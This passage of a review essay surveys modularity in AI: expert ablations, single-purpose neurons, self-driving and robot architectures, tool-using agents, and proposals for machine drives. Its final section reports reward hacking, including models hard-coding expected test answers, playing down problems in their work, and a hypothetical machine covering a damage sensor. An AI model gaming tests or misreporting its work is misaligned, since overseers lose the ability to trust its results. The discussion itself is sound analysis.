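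Without the Arabic family, the penalty $-\log p$ on Arabic text rose by 1.80 per token, which means the model gave the correct next token about a sixth of its previous probability. The limit from the random sets was 0.64. The largest side effect was a rise of 0.43 on English, about a quarter of the main effect, so Arabic passed both tests comfortably. Spanish and mathematics also passed on the raw figures, Spanish by only 0.002, but only Arabic still passed after the team allowed for statistical uncertainty.

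The other families mostly did matter for their own subjects, but disabling them also hurt performance in other subjects. Disabling the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 16 points on a mathematics test and 11 points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that the two share experts. But the mathematics test had only 25 problems, so 16 points is four problems, and the margin of error is wide. The results also depended on how the team measured harm. Disabling the code family made the model much worse at predicting code but did not change its accuracy on 60 programming problems, though a test that small could easily miss a small effect.

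The method may also have hidden some specialisation. The team seems to have disabled experts with the same 16 numbers in every layer, but the numbering is arbitrary, so expert 30 in one layer has no special connection with expert 30 in the next. A family chosen separately for each layer might have been more selective.

### Why the two results can both be right

Some of the difference comes from how much of the model the researchers disrupted. Salomone and colleagues disabled an eighth of the experts, while the main experiment by Han and colleagues changed one neuron in a thousand. Han and colleagues also found that the division weakens as the sets of neurons grow. With the top 5 per cent of neurons, the overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent between them. In one model, disrupting that many neurons lowered performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points outside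 it. The drop outside was more than a third of the drop within, so on average these larger sets would have failed the selectivity rule that Salomone and colleagues used. The neurons that matter most for a task are fairly specialised, more so than those that matter less.

The studies also drew different boundaries. Han and colleagues' scheme groups mathematics and code under formal reasoning, so from their results one would expect disabling the code experts to harm mathematics, as it did. Arabic, Chinese and Spanish all fall under language. Salomone and colleagues mostly looked for divisions within these domains, and their failure to find them isn't evidence against a split between language and reasoning.

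The kind of part also differs. An expert contains many neurons, and the router chooses experts partly to spread the work evenly, so one expert may hold neurons for several domains. Salomone and colleagues also found that how often the router used an expert was a poor guide to its selectivity. Disabling up to 32 of the most widely used experts lowered accuracy on general questions by only about 11 points, with no sudden collapse, so other experts could evidently do much of the same work.

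The boundaries between experts don't fully explain how a model divides its work. In Qwen3, another mixture of experts, the experts for different languages overlapped much more with one another than with the experts for other tasks (60 per cent against 19). In Command A+ the figures were 49 and 40 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the tasks and texts differed, but the split between language and other abilities may be much weaker in some models than in others. MiCRo's designers trained specialities into its experts, which kept them afterwards, so such models can learn a stronger division than the one in Command A+.

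### Neurons with one main job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. Cammarata argued that researchers had been mostly mistaken in their long-held view that individual neurons were the wrong thing to study because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

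What counts as one job is partly a matter of judgement. One neuron that Cammarata describes responds strongly to the *Titanic*, but more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another responded at first to the letters "iy", then also to "diy" and later to "do it yourself". Cammarata says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activity and shouldn't be taken as precise. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch.

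Other work supports at least part of the argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them active. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described about as compactly using neurons as using the artificial features researchers had developed to replace them.

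A neuron with one job is far from being a module. The "John" neuron helps with both computing and religion, and an arithmetic problem about the *Titanic* might use the *Titanic* neuron along with neurons for addition. A model could consist entirely of such specialised neurons without having any larger specialised parts. It would then be rather like Hanson's toolbox, where general abilities come from combining many small tools.

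A model may still need many neurons even if each one does a single job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, found that a mixture of experts lost little accuracy when they kept only the most active 8 per cent or so of the neurons in the chosen experts. The forum writer inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied a similar test to 23 models. The share of neurons needed for each token fell as models grew, from 38 to 22 per cent in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

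### What a lesion can't prove

In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried their field's methods on a machine that people already understand completely. For *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they simulated the 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked which games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game.

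Each transistor does a tiny operation, such as part of an addition, that any program can use. The three games happen to depend on different operations at the start, so a neuroscientist who knew nothing about the chip might have wrongly concluded that some transistors were specialised for *Donkey Kong*. The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game needed, but not what those transistors were for.

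Han and colleagues have better evidence than this, because they chose neurons using one task and tested them on others. Neurons chosen for symbolic addition also mattered for logic puzzles and computer code but hardly at all for physics, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the neurons might do something simpler than formal reasoning that all these tasks need, such as keeping track of symbols. The researchers also chose four domains, and set the software that grouped the tasks to make four groups. Many of the tasks have never been tried in a brain scanner, so matching them to a human brain network is a guess, though a reasonable one.

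He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend asking separately what a system computes, what procedure it follows and which parts carry out that procedure. A cash register, for example, adds. It may do so by carrying digits from right to left, using either gears or silicon. Disabling parts of a system mostly helps answer the last question. To show that a group of neurons does formal reasoning, researchers would have to work out the steps the neurons perform and predict how the model would behave on new problems.

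Redundancy can also hide what a part does. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to that fact.

### The problem or the text

Han and colleagues compare their result to the evolution of wings in both birds and bats. When two lineages independently arrive at the same solution, the problem probably favours it. By the same reasoning, if brains and transformers both separate language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, the division may be a general principle of intelligent systems.

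The comparison between brains and language models is weaker because the models learn from text that human brains produced. People write mathematics in textbooks and describe feelings in novels, and they seldom do both in the same paragraph. A network that learned to separate these kinds of writing could form much the same groups of neurons even if that were not the best way to divide intelligence. The controls for vocabulary reduce this worry but do not remove it, because they compare the words in the test prompts, not the arrangement of the training text.

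There is some evidence that training can divide a network into specialised parts without human text. The networks that came to separate faces from other objects were trained on photographs, and so was AlexNet, which came to separate colour from edges. But people took those photographs and chose the categories, and none of these networks reasoned.

Researchers could test the two explanations by training language models on two collections of documents containing the same facts and problems. In one, each document would keep to a single domain, as most human writing does. In the other, every document would mix arithmetic, physics and people's motives. If the neurons divided equally well in both models, the division would probably come from the problems themselves. If the mixed collection produced a capable model with much weaker divisions, the human pattern would look more like something learned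 from the way people write. Like the MiCRo experiment, this test would leave out drives, reflexes and sources of reward, which none of the 46 tasks involves.

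## Deployed systems: cars, robots and software agents

The AI in a driverless taxi has to make few errors, react within a fraction of a second and run on a computer that fits in the car, and the company that sells the rides has to convince regulators that the system is safe. Such demands have led companies to different mixtures of uniform and divided design, and self-driving car companies have argued about the choice most openly.

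### From a pipeline to end-to-end training

Early self-driving systems were pipelines. A perception stage turned sensor data into a list of objects, a prediction stage estimated where each object would go, and a planning stage chose a path. Alex Kendall, who runs the London company Wayve, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that in 2017 engineers largely built these components by hand. The perception stage often had its own specialised modules, such as one that detected pedestrians and another that detected when a light had turned green.

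Programmers also decided what each stage passed to the next. A record for a car might hold its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Anything the programmers left out never reached the planner. The planner also needed explicit rules, and these were hard to write. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, gives the example of a large puddle on a two-way road. A driver with a clear view ahead will move briefly into the oncoming lane to avoid it. To write this as a rule, a programmer has to score how bad it is to drive through the puddle and how bad it is to use the wrong lane, and both scores change with the situation.

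End-to-end training lets the final driving decision shape every earlier stage. Let $z$ be what perception passes on, $a$ the resulting action, $L$ the penalty for driving badly and $\theta$ the weights of the perception stage. Training adjusts those weights according to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

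The middle term on the right measures how much the action depends on perception's output. If perception misplaces a parked car on a side street, the action hardly changes, so training hardly corrects the error. If it misplaces a cyclist just ahead, the correction is large. A perception stage trained separately to match human labels of objects gets no such signal about which errors matter for driving.

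This formula doesn't require perception and planning to be one uniform network. Understanding AI quotes Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, who points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training and that a network with modules can still be trained this way. The modules then share a single learning rule. Companies that all advertise end-to-end AI may therefore be selling quite different designs.

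### Tesla, Waymo and Wayve

Tesla's design is the closest to uniform. One network takes in video from seven or eight cameras, along with sound, speed and route, and produces the next steering and acceleration commands. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) gives a rough figure of two billion tokens for 30 seconds of input, which the network must reduce to about two. It argues against separate perception and planning stages because information is lost between them, especially about how uncertain the perception is. A single network also takes a predictable time to run, while a system with branches can take longer in some situations than in others.

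Tesla's network can also output the positions of objects, the state of traffic lights and an explanation in words of its actions. Engineers use these outputs to find the cause of a mistake. They restore only some of the old pipeline's transparency, because the network might detect a cyclist correctly and still give the cyclist too little weight when it steers.

Each car has two Tesla chips with separate power supplies. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) explains that each chip runs a copy of the network, the copies check each other, and either chip can drive the car if the other fails. This protects well against broken hardware but probably much less well against bad judgement, because two copies of a network will tend to make the same mistake.

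Waymo also trains its driving network end to end, but *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large parts within it. A sensor fusion encoder quickly locates objects by combining data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for instance, this model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route, even if the lane is physically clear. A decoder uses the output of the other two parts to predict what other road users will do and to choose a path. A separate validation layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it.

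Waymo had tried a design closer to Tesla's with EMMA, a research model built on Gemini that went directly from camera images to driving paths. Its researchers found that EMMA was poor at spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) still describes vision-language models as too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial awareness to work alone. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems cannot meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates.

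Wayve uses one large network that works with different sets of sensors and needs no detailed maps. Kendall thinks that combining a learned system with a rule-based one often gets "the worst of both worlds", but he also says that more data alone won't remove dangerous errors and that the architecture has to be safe by design. Understanding AI pointed out a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram and an earlier company post about giving its models an "innate safety reflex". Wayve develops this reflex partly in simulation, so it is innate only in that the car has it before driving on the road. The Reuters reporter Norihiko Shirouzu adds that the system produces a safety map of surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths.

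| | Tesla | Waymo | Wayve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving network | One network | Fast encoder, slow vision-language model and decoder | One network with a safety subsystem |
| Separate check in the car | A second copy of the network | Validation layer of a different design | Not disclosed |
| Sensors | Cameras | Cameras, lidar and radar | Depends on the car |
| Detailed maps | No | Yes | No |

None of the three has kept the old pipeline. Waymo's encoder still handles perception, but prediction and planning now share a decoder. Waymo says its earlier collection of small modules had become impossible to maintain. It still separates fast work from slow work, and driving from checking.

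A checker needs to be separate because it is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the driver. Suppose a driving network proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 miles and a checker misses one dangerous path in 100. If the checker's misses are independent of the driver's errors, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million miles. If the checker learned from the same data and misses half of the driver's errors, one gets through every 200,000 miles. Training the two together to drive well could easily make their mistakes more alike. This is one of the better arguments for a division that a designer has to impose, though it applies to any fallible system whose errors are serious, however intelligent the system is.

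The companies' safety statistics can't show which design drives better. Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. Tesla compares people who use its software, mostly while supervising it, with people who drive Teslas themselves. Wayve began supervised public rides in London with Uber only on 3 September 2026, according to Futurum's *Wayve and Uber Put British AI on London’s Roads*. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Shirouzu that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop and deploy, but would not call either approach safer.

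Some evidence supports the first part of Khastgir's view. Wayve demonstrated a Nissan to journalists in Tokyo four months after it first drove there, and Elluswamy says that Tesla's software worked in China before the company had any Chinese training data. One large network may still be hard to maintain. Mobileye's *Are We on the Edge of a ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving* objects that engineers have to balance every update to such a model carefully. Elluswamy argues that separate modules are harder to maintain, because fixing one problem tends to cause another, whereas a large enough network can learn from all the difficult cases at once. Neither Mobileye nor Tesla has published measurements that would settle the disagreement.

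### Two speeds in one robot

A humanoid robot can take a second or more to interpret a request such as "put the cups away", but it must correct its grip in less than a second when a cup is slipping. Robot makers have therefore often paired a large, slow network with a small, fast one.

The American company Figure described a clear example in February 2025, a robot control system called Helix. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters processes the scene and the instruction, and updates its output seven to nine times a second. A second network, with 80 million parameters, takes that output together with new camera images and sets the position of the robot's arms, hands, head and torso 200 times a second. The large network's output is a list of numbers. Figure trained the two networks together, so training determined what those numbers mean.

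Figure did not simply run the large network faster because that would take too much memory bandwidth. At two bytes per parameter, each pass through the large network reads 14 gigabytes of weights from memory. Two hundred passes a second would require 2.8 terabytes a second, a rate typical of data-centre hardware, while the small network needs only 32 gigabytes a second. Dividing the work between two networks keeps the computation within what a battery-powered robot can do. Better chips would make the division less necessary, so it is weak evidence that intelligence itself requires two parts.

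In January 2026 Figure added a third network to Helix, with about 10 million parameters, which controls balance and contact a thousand times a second. The company trained it in simulation with reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), using recorded human movement as a reference. The original two networks had learned by imitating people who operated robots remotely. Helix's parts now differ in how they learn as well as in size, and none of the controlled comparisons of AI models tested parts that learn in different ways.

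Google DeepMind sells the two parts of its robot system as separate models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes an "embodied reasoning" model, which talks to people, plans tasks lasting several minutes and tracks their progress, and an action model, which converts images and instructions into movement. The reasoning model can retry a failed step and stop the robot when a person comes too close. Each model is fairly general within its role. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the same trained action model controlled a humanoid with two types of hand and a pair of arms on a stand.

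The product page for the next version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes each model as having "a specialist role". The company announced this version in November 2026, along with a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid made by Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the planner kept track of the workflow while the action model moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts this covers or how fast the robot worked. If each attempt means one bracket, a line that handles a thousand brackets a day would have about 40 failures.

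Tesla is trying to avoid this division in robots as well as in cars. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Kurek describes large models that control the company's wheeled and legged robots end to end, from camera pixels to movement. Elluswamy says that a network that generates realistic video for testing the cars needed only some extra data to do the same for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot.

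The video network is better evidence about prediction than about control, because a network can generate a convincing view of a factory from a walking robot without being able to keep the robot upright. A single network also has to meet the speed requirement that led Figure to use two networks. Elluswamy's evidence that one network can react fast enough comes from cars, which don't fall over if a command arrives slightly late.

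### Agents made of one model and many tools

A software agent is usually one general model inside a loop. An ordinary program gives the model an instruction and a list of tools, such as a web search, a calculator or a way to run code. The model writes either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it writes a request, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again. An agent fixing a bug might search the code for a function, read the file, and then keep changing a line and running the tests until they pass.

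Memory works in much the same way. Using a model normally doesn't change its weights, so anything it should remember from last week has to be stored outside it, in files or a database. Many systems convert each stored passage into a list of numbers $v$ and the current question into a similar list $q$, and retrieve the passages with the highest

$$\text{similarity}(q,v) = \frac{q\cdot v}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

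which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The program then adds the retrieved passages to the text that the model reads.

The model in such an agent may be a plain transformer, but the whole system is specialised in the sense that ablation tests measure. An agent that loses its search tool can't find this morning's news but can still do algebra, and one that loses its memory can still write a program but can't recall which programming language the user prefers. The system is also structurally modular, because its parts communicate through a narrow channel. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits, so a 500-token request carries at most about 8,300 bits. The original transformer of 2017 passed about as much between two layers for each token, since 512 numbers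 at 16 bits each make 8,192 bits.

Builders have practical reasons to divide the work this way. A calculator gives exact answers using almost no computing power, and a company can correct a database entry much more easily than it can change one fact inside a network. But most of these tools already existed because people needed them, and people without a notebook or calculator are still considered intelligent. The need for external memory is more basic, but it arises because builders leave the weights fixed during use. A model that kept learning safely might need much less of it.

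Developers often divide the work further by running several copies of one model, such as one to write code and another to review it. The copies share all their weights and differ only in the text they receive, so each keeps its role only while its instructions assign it. The copies divide the work without being specialised parts, and the reviewer may miss an error for the same reason that the writer made it, much like the two copies in a Tesla.

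### A weakness in seeing

Waymo's complaint about spatial awareness matches a weakness in general-purpose models. Understanding AI explains that such models can't always locate objects in an image precisely, and that they may overlook objects or report ones that aren't there. One plausible explanation is that the network loses a detail, such as which of two lines is longer, when it first converts the picture into tokens, and later reasoning can't recover it. Tools may sometimes help, for example by letting the model enlarge part of a picture and look again.

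A designer can't tell from this weakness alone whether to add a specialised part for vision or remove one. Developers of the leading closed models rarely disclose whether they use a separate image encoder, and in controlled tests a trained encoder's advantage shrank as models grew. Waymo addressed the weakness by adding lidar and a network designed for precise locations, which improve both the information the system receives and how the system processes it.

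### What the builders stand to gain

Companies usually describe their designs when they have something to sell or defend. Waymo published its architecture in December 2025 after several deadly incidents involving pets. In *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, Jones (2025) interprets the disclosure as an attempt to build trust. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo because of its long head start. Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and Wayve play down the divisions in their systems because investors like the comparison with the big language-model companies. Mobileye calls full end-to-end driving overkill, but it sells a competing system.

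Past decisions and investments also limit what a company can change. Tesla has shipped its self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles that have no lidar, so it could not adopt Waymo's design without new hardware. Waymo has spent more than 15 years on sensors, maps and tests that suit its approach. Wayve has raised $2.8 billion, according to Shirouzu, largely on the promise of one system for any car.

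Evidence from a company is stronger when it goes against the company's interests. Waymo had the most invested in small specialised modules but replaced them with a few large networks. Wayve has the most to gain from describing its system as one network, yet its own diagram includes a safety subsystem.

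## Design proposals: what could replace the brain's innate drives

Proposals for giving an artificial mind a counterpart to the brain's drives rest more on argument than on tests. An animal gets many of its goals from the steering subsystem, the mostly innate circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer who turned to neuroscience, thinks an intelligent machine can do without it. Steven Byrnes, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone and the AI researcher Yann LeCun want engineers to build a replacement. The large AI companies instead train goals into the same uniform network that does everything else, and this is the only one of these approaches with a long record of use.

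### A cortex without drives

Hawkins calls the neocortex the new brain and everything else the old brain. This repeats MacLean's mistake about their ages, but Hawkins's argument doesn't depend on the dates. His 2021 book *A Thousand Brains* compares the neocortex to a map, which can show how to reach a place but doesn't create a desire to go there. Hawkins describes a hungry person whose neocortex has learned two places to find food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The old brain supplies the hunger and the fear that rules out the field, so a machine with only the equivalent of a neocortex would have neither.

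Hawkins would still give machines goals. He points out that robots sent to build a base on Mars couldn't just sit idle. He expects engineers to add suitable goals and simple safeguards, like a car's automatic brakes, without copying the drives that evolution produced.

His team's design, described in *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), consists of many copies of one learning module, sensor modules that supply their input, and a motor system. The learning modules can output goal-states, conditions for the rest of the system to bring about. The first working version, Monty, recognises an object by moving a sensor over it while the learning modules vote on what it is. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that Monty compares favourably with deep learning in the computation it uses, and needs much less when it explores an object efficiently. But people chose the task, and it tested only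 perception, so it can't show whether such a learner could decide for itself what to do next.

Byrnes accepts much of Hawkins's picture of the cortex but thinks that motivation has to come in earlier, because thinking itself involves choices. Someone with a hard problem may break it into parts, look for an analogy or abandon a dead end. Byrnes argues that a system that learns only to predict accurately has no basis for choosing among these, just as it has none for choosing whether to move its arm. The predictions "I will move my arm" and "I will keep my arm still" would each come true if the system acted on it.

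The development of language models partly supports Byrnes. Models trained only on text could answer many questions immediately, and companies then added reinforcement learning to make them better at long chains of reasoning. But the reward is often just for correct answers, and can be as simple as a check on the final answer. A thinking machine may therefore need some source of motivation, but not anything like hunger or fear.

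### How fixed circuits could guide a learner

In Byrnes's account, the learning subsystem learns from scratch, meaning its output is useless to the animal at first, like that of a network with random weights. He thinks it makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. The steering subsystem produces some behaviour directly and sends signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns to do.

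A mouse's escape reflex has to work the first time a bird attacks, so the genome must connect it to something that detects birds. The genome can't connect it to bird-detecting neurons in the visual cortex, because it doesn't specify which cortical neurons will come to represent a bird, or whether any will. The superior colliculus has its own crude detector that the reflex can use instead. Byrnes would give a machine two visual systems as well, though some writers consider having two a clumsy accident of evolution.

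A crude detector can't by itself account for human feelings such as the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires, an example Marblestone gives in Asterisk. The shame seems to depend on an innate circuit, but no innate circuit can contain the concept of a scientist. Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors that he calls thought assessors. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one response of the steering subsystem, such as crying or fleeing. Learning strengthens the connections that improve the prediction and weakens the rest. The steering subsystem can then use the prediction as an input, and so respond to a thought whose content it can't represent.

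Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. Many biologists think it evolved to signal that a fight is only play. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger, such as being batted or tickled, but has no other reason to think it is in serious trouble. On this account, a baby laughs at tickling and peekaboo without having learned to.

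A simple learning rule shows how an assessor could build on this. Let $x_i$ be the activity of neuron $i$ in the cortex, $w_i$ the strength of its connection to the laughter assessor, and $y$ the actual laughter signal, which is 1 or 0. The assessor predicts $\hat y$ and corrects its connections after each event:

$$\hat y = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = \eta\,(y-\hat y)\,x_i$$

Here $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, and we can take it to be 0.1. Suppose that one neuron is active during peekaboo and another whenever the baby is in its high chair, and that both connections start at zero. The first time the baby laughs at peekaboo in the chair, both connections rise to 0.1. At the next meal the baby sits in the chair and doesn't laugh, so the chair's connection falls to 0.09. After many games and meals, the connection for peekaboo approaches 1 and the one for the chair approaches 0.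 Byrnes's theory doesn't depend on this exact rule, and any similar one would have the same effect.

Years later, the child's cortex has neurons for puns and awkward silences. If these situations also combine a slight threat with overall safety, the assessor can learn to predict laughter from them, and the person laughs at things that no gene describes. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors. One of them predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, so thoughts about the steps toward a goal can become rewarding too. For example, a robot building a Mars base may need a gear, and the gear may need a lubricant. The part that evaluates the robot's plans doesn't need a concept of lubricant if it can learn that thoughts about finding one tend to lead to success.

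Some biological evidence fits Byrnes's theory. A fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of its learning centre, the mushroom body. This is what one would expect if each compartment learned a different prediction. Young songbirds practise by comparing their notes with a memory of an older bird's song, and their dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes. When a bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. Reward in these birds depends on something learned and on the social setting, as the theory requires.

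In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman presented a computer model of a similar process. The program started with a simple detector for one object setting another in motion, used it to learn what hands look like, and then used hands to learn where people are looking. This is good evidence that a system can use simple innate signals to learn more complicated concepts, at least in vision. But nobody has identified an assessor for shame in a human brain, and Marblestone thinks proper tests may require very large brain-mapping projects.

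### Which drives a machine would need

Byrnes doesn't think a machine needs the whole human set of innate drives, but he considers curiosity essential, at least early in training. Many learning programs failed at the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* because they almost never reached a reward by accident, until researchers also rewarded them for finding something new. Undirected curiosity could lead a machine to spend its time on patterns in clouds, so Byrnes suspects that it would also need an innate pull towards people, language or technology. Language models avoid this problem because their developers choose their training data.

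Social instincts, by contrast, don't seem necessary for intelligence. Some people with little sympathy or remorse plan well, understand science, and can describe what ethics requires without feeling moved by it. A company could therefore build a very capable machine whose main drive was to increase a bank balance. A drive to do what a human supervisor wants would be more attractive, but Byrnes says no one knows how to write one.

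### The sweet lesson and the fixed cost

Marblestone turns this account into advice for engineers. He argues that AI depends on architectures, learning rules and training signals, and that researchers have largely mastered the first two but hardly explored the third. He calls the idea that brains contain their own teachers the "sweet lesson" of neuroscience, in contrast to Sutton's "bitter lesson". The two are more compatible than their names suggest, because Sutton warns against building human knowledge into a learner, and Marblestone wants to keep the general learner and improve what it learns from. However, a hand-written reward is still a kind of human knowledge, so Sutton's warning could apply to it too.

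LeCun's design from 2022 is the most specific engineering proposal of this type. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a machine that uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of its actions, and a cost module that reduces each predicted situation to one number, the machine's discomfort. The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage or the violation of a built-in rule. The critic is trainable and predicts the intrinsic cost in future. If $s$ is a situation, the total is

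$$C(s) = \mathrm{IC}(s) + \mathrm{TC}(s)$$

where $\mathrm{IC}$ is the intrinsic cost and $\mathrm{TC}$ is the critic's prediction. A robot with a low battery might feel no discomfort yet, so $\mathrm{IC}$ is zero, but the critic has learned what usually follows and $\mathrm{TC}$ is high. The robot looks for a charger. The critic does roughly the job of Byrnes's thought assessors, although it predicts a single quantity where Byrnes proposes many.

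Byrnes criticised the design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun's paper, as quoted there, predicts that such machines will have the equivalent of emotions. It also requires that the intrinsic cost never change through learning or outside interference, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. Byrnes sees a difficulty in deciding what this fixed part should contain. A fixed rule can easily detect a low battery, but kindness is much harder to define. A rule that reads raw camera images has to detect kindness from pixels. If the rule instead reads the concepts that the machine has learned, the meaning of its inputs may shift as learning continues. Some learned connection between the fixed rule and the learned concepts, like a thought assessor, seems unavoidable, and that connection can be wrong.

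LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist and started AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports funding of $1.03 billion for the company. It also describes papers from May 2026 that support the theory behind LeCun's approach, in which a network predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. The same papers found that current models are still brittle. In September a vice president of the company said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). This work is on the world model, and AMI Labs has not published a test of a complete agent with a fixed intrinsic cost, so the part of LeCun's design that most resembles a hypothalamus is still an idea.

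### Training goals into the network

AI companies have no separate module for drives inside their models. They begin with a network trained to predict text and then change its weights to make some kinds of behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$. The usual method chooses scores so that

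$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 88 per cent of the time. Training then adjusts the main model to produce answers with high scores. For mathematics and programming, companies often replace the reward model with an automatic grader that checks the answer or runs tests on the code. Companies also train models with written principles. For example, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) mostly explains why the model should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few very serious cases.

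Chen and Macosko think this approach lacks something basic. They argue that current models grow much as the cortex does, by adding more of the same, and that developers attach goals only afterwards. Evolution, by contrast, gave animals many drives that oppose and limit one another. The difficulty of making AI do what people intend may therefore come from "architectural under-specification", meaning that models have no objectives as detailed as the brain's. They add that human feedback can lower a model's scores on some benchmarks even while making it safer and more useful.

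This charge is partly fair, since a grader that runs ten tests on a program doesn't measure anything the tests leave out. But a reward model is a large network trained on a great many human judgements, so it isn't obviously simpler than a hypothalamus. It does reduce everything to one score, but so does LeCun's cost module. Chen and Macosko also mention AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess with a reward of +1 for winning and –1 for losing, so a detailed objective isn't necessary for great ability. It may still be necessary for good conduct, which, unlike chess, has no single outcome that defines success.

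Developers also have an advantage over evolution. A genome can't refer to honesty, which is why Byrnes's theory needs thought assessors. A language model has already learned what people mean by honesty, so a trainer can use the word. The model must still be motivated to be honest, because it could understand honesty perfectly and not act on it, like a person without remorse. Chen and Macosko may be right that a richer set of objectives would help, but they report no experiment in which it did. Developers could also add objectives to the training without adding a new part to the network.

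### Shortcuts to reward

Every system that learns from a reward can find a way to get it without doing what the designer wanted. Chen and Macosko describe an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but scored more points by turning in circles to collect power-ups. Similarly, according to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely write programs that contain the expected test answers, or play down problems in their work.

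Brains are vulnerable too. Chen and Macosko compare the boat to a person who satisfies an evolved appetite with refined sugar. They also describe caribou that still time their migration by day length, although climate change has shifted when the plants they eat grow. These examples weaken Chen and Macosko's own case for detailed drives. A long list of drives may close some loopholes, but people still become addicted to drugs even though the hypothalamus and brainstem contain thousands of cell types.

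A hard-wired cost like LeCun's would stop training from rewriting the objective, but it wouldn't stop the machine from tampering with the objective's inputs, for example by covering a damage sensor instead of avoiding damage. The learned predictors can also come to disagree with the fixed part. Byrnes gives the example of Hawkins, whose book recommends that the neocortex thwart the old brain. If people can use reasoning to defy their own drives, a machine might do the same with drives that its designers want it to keep.

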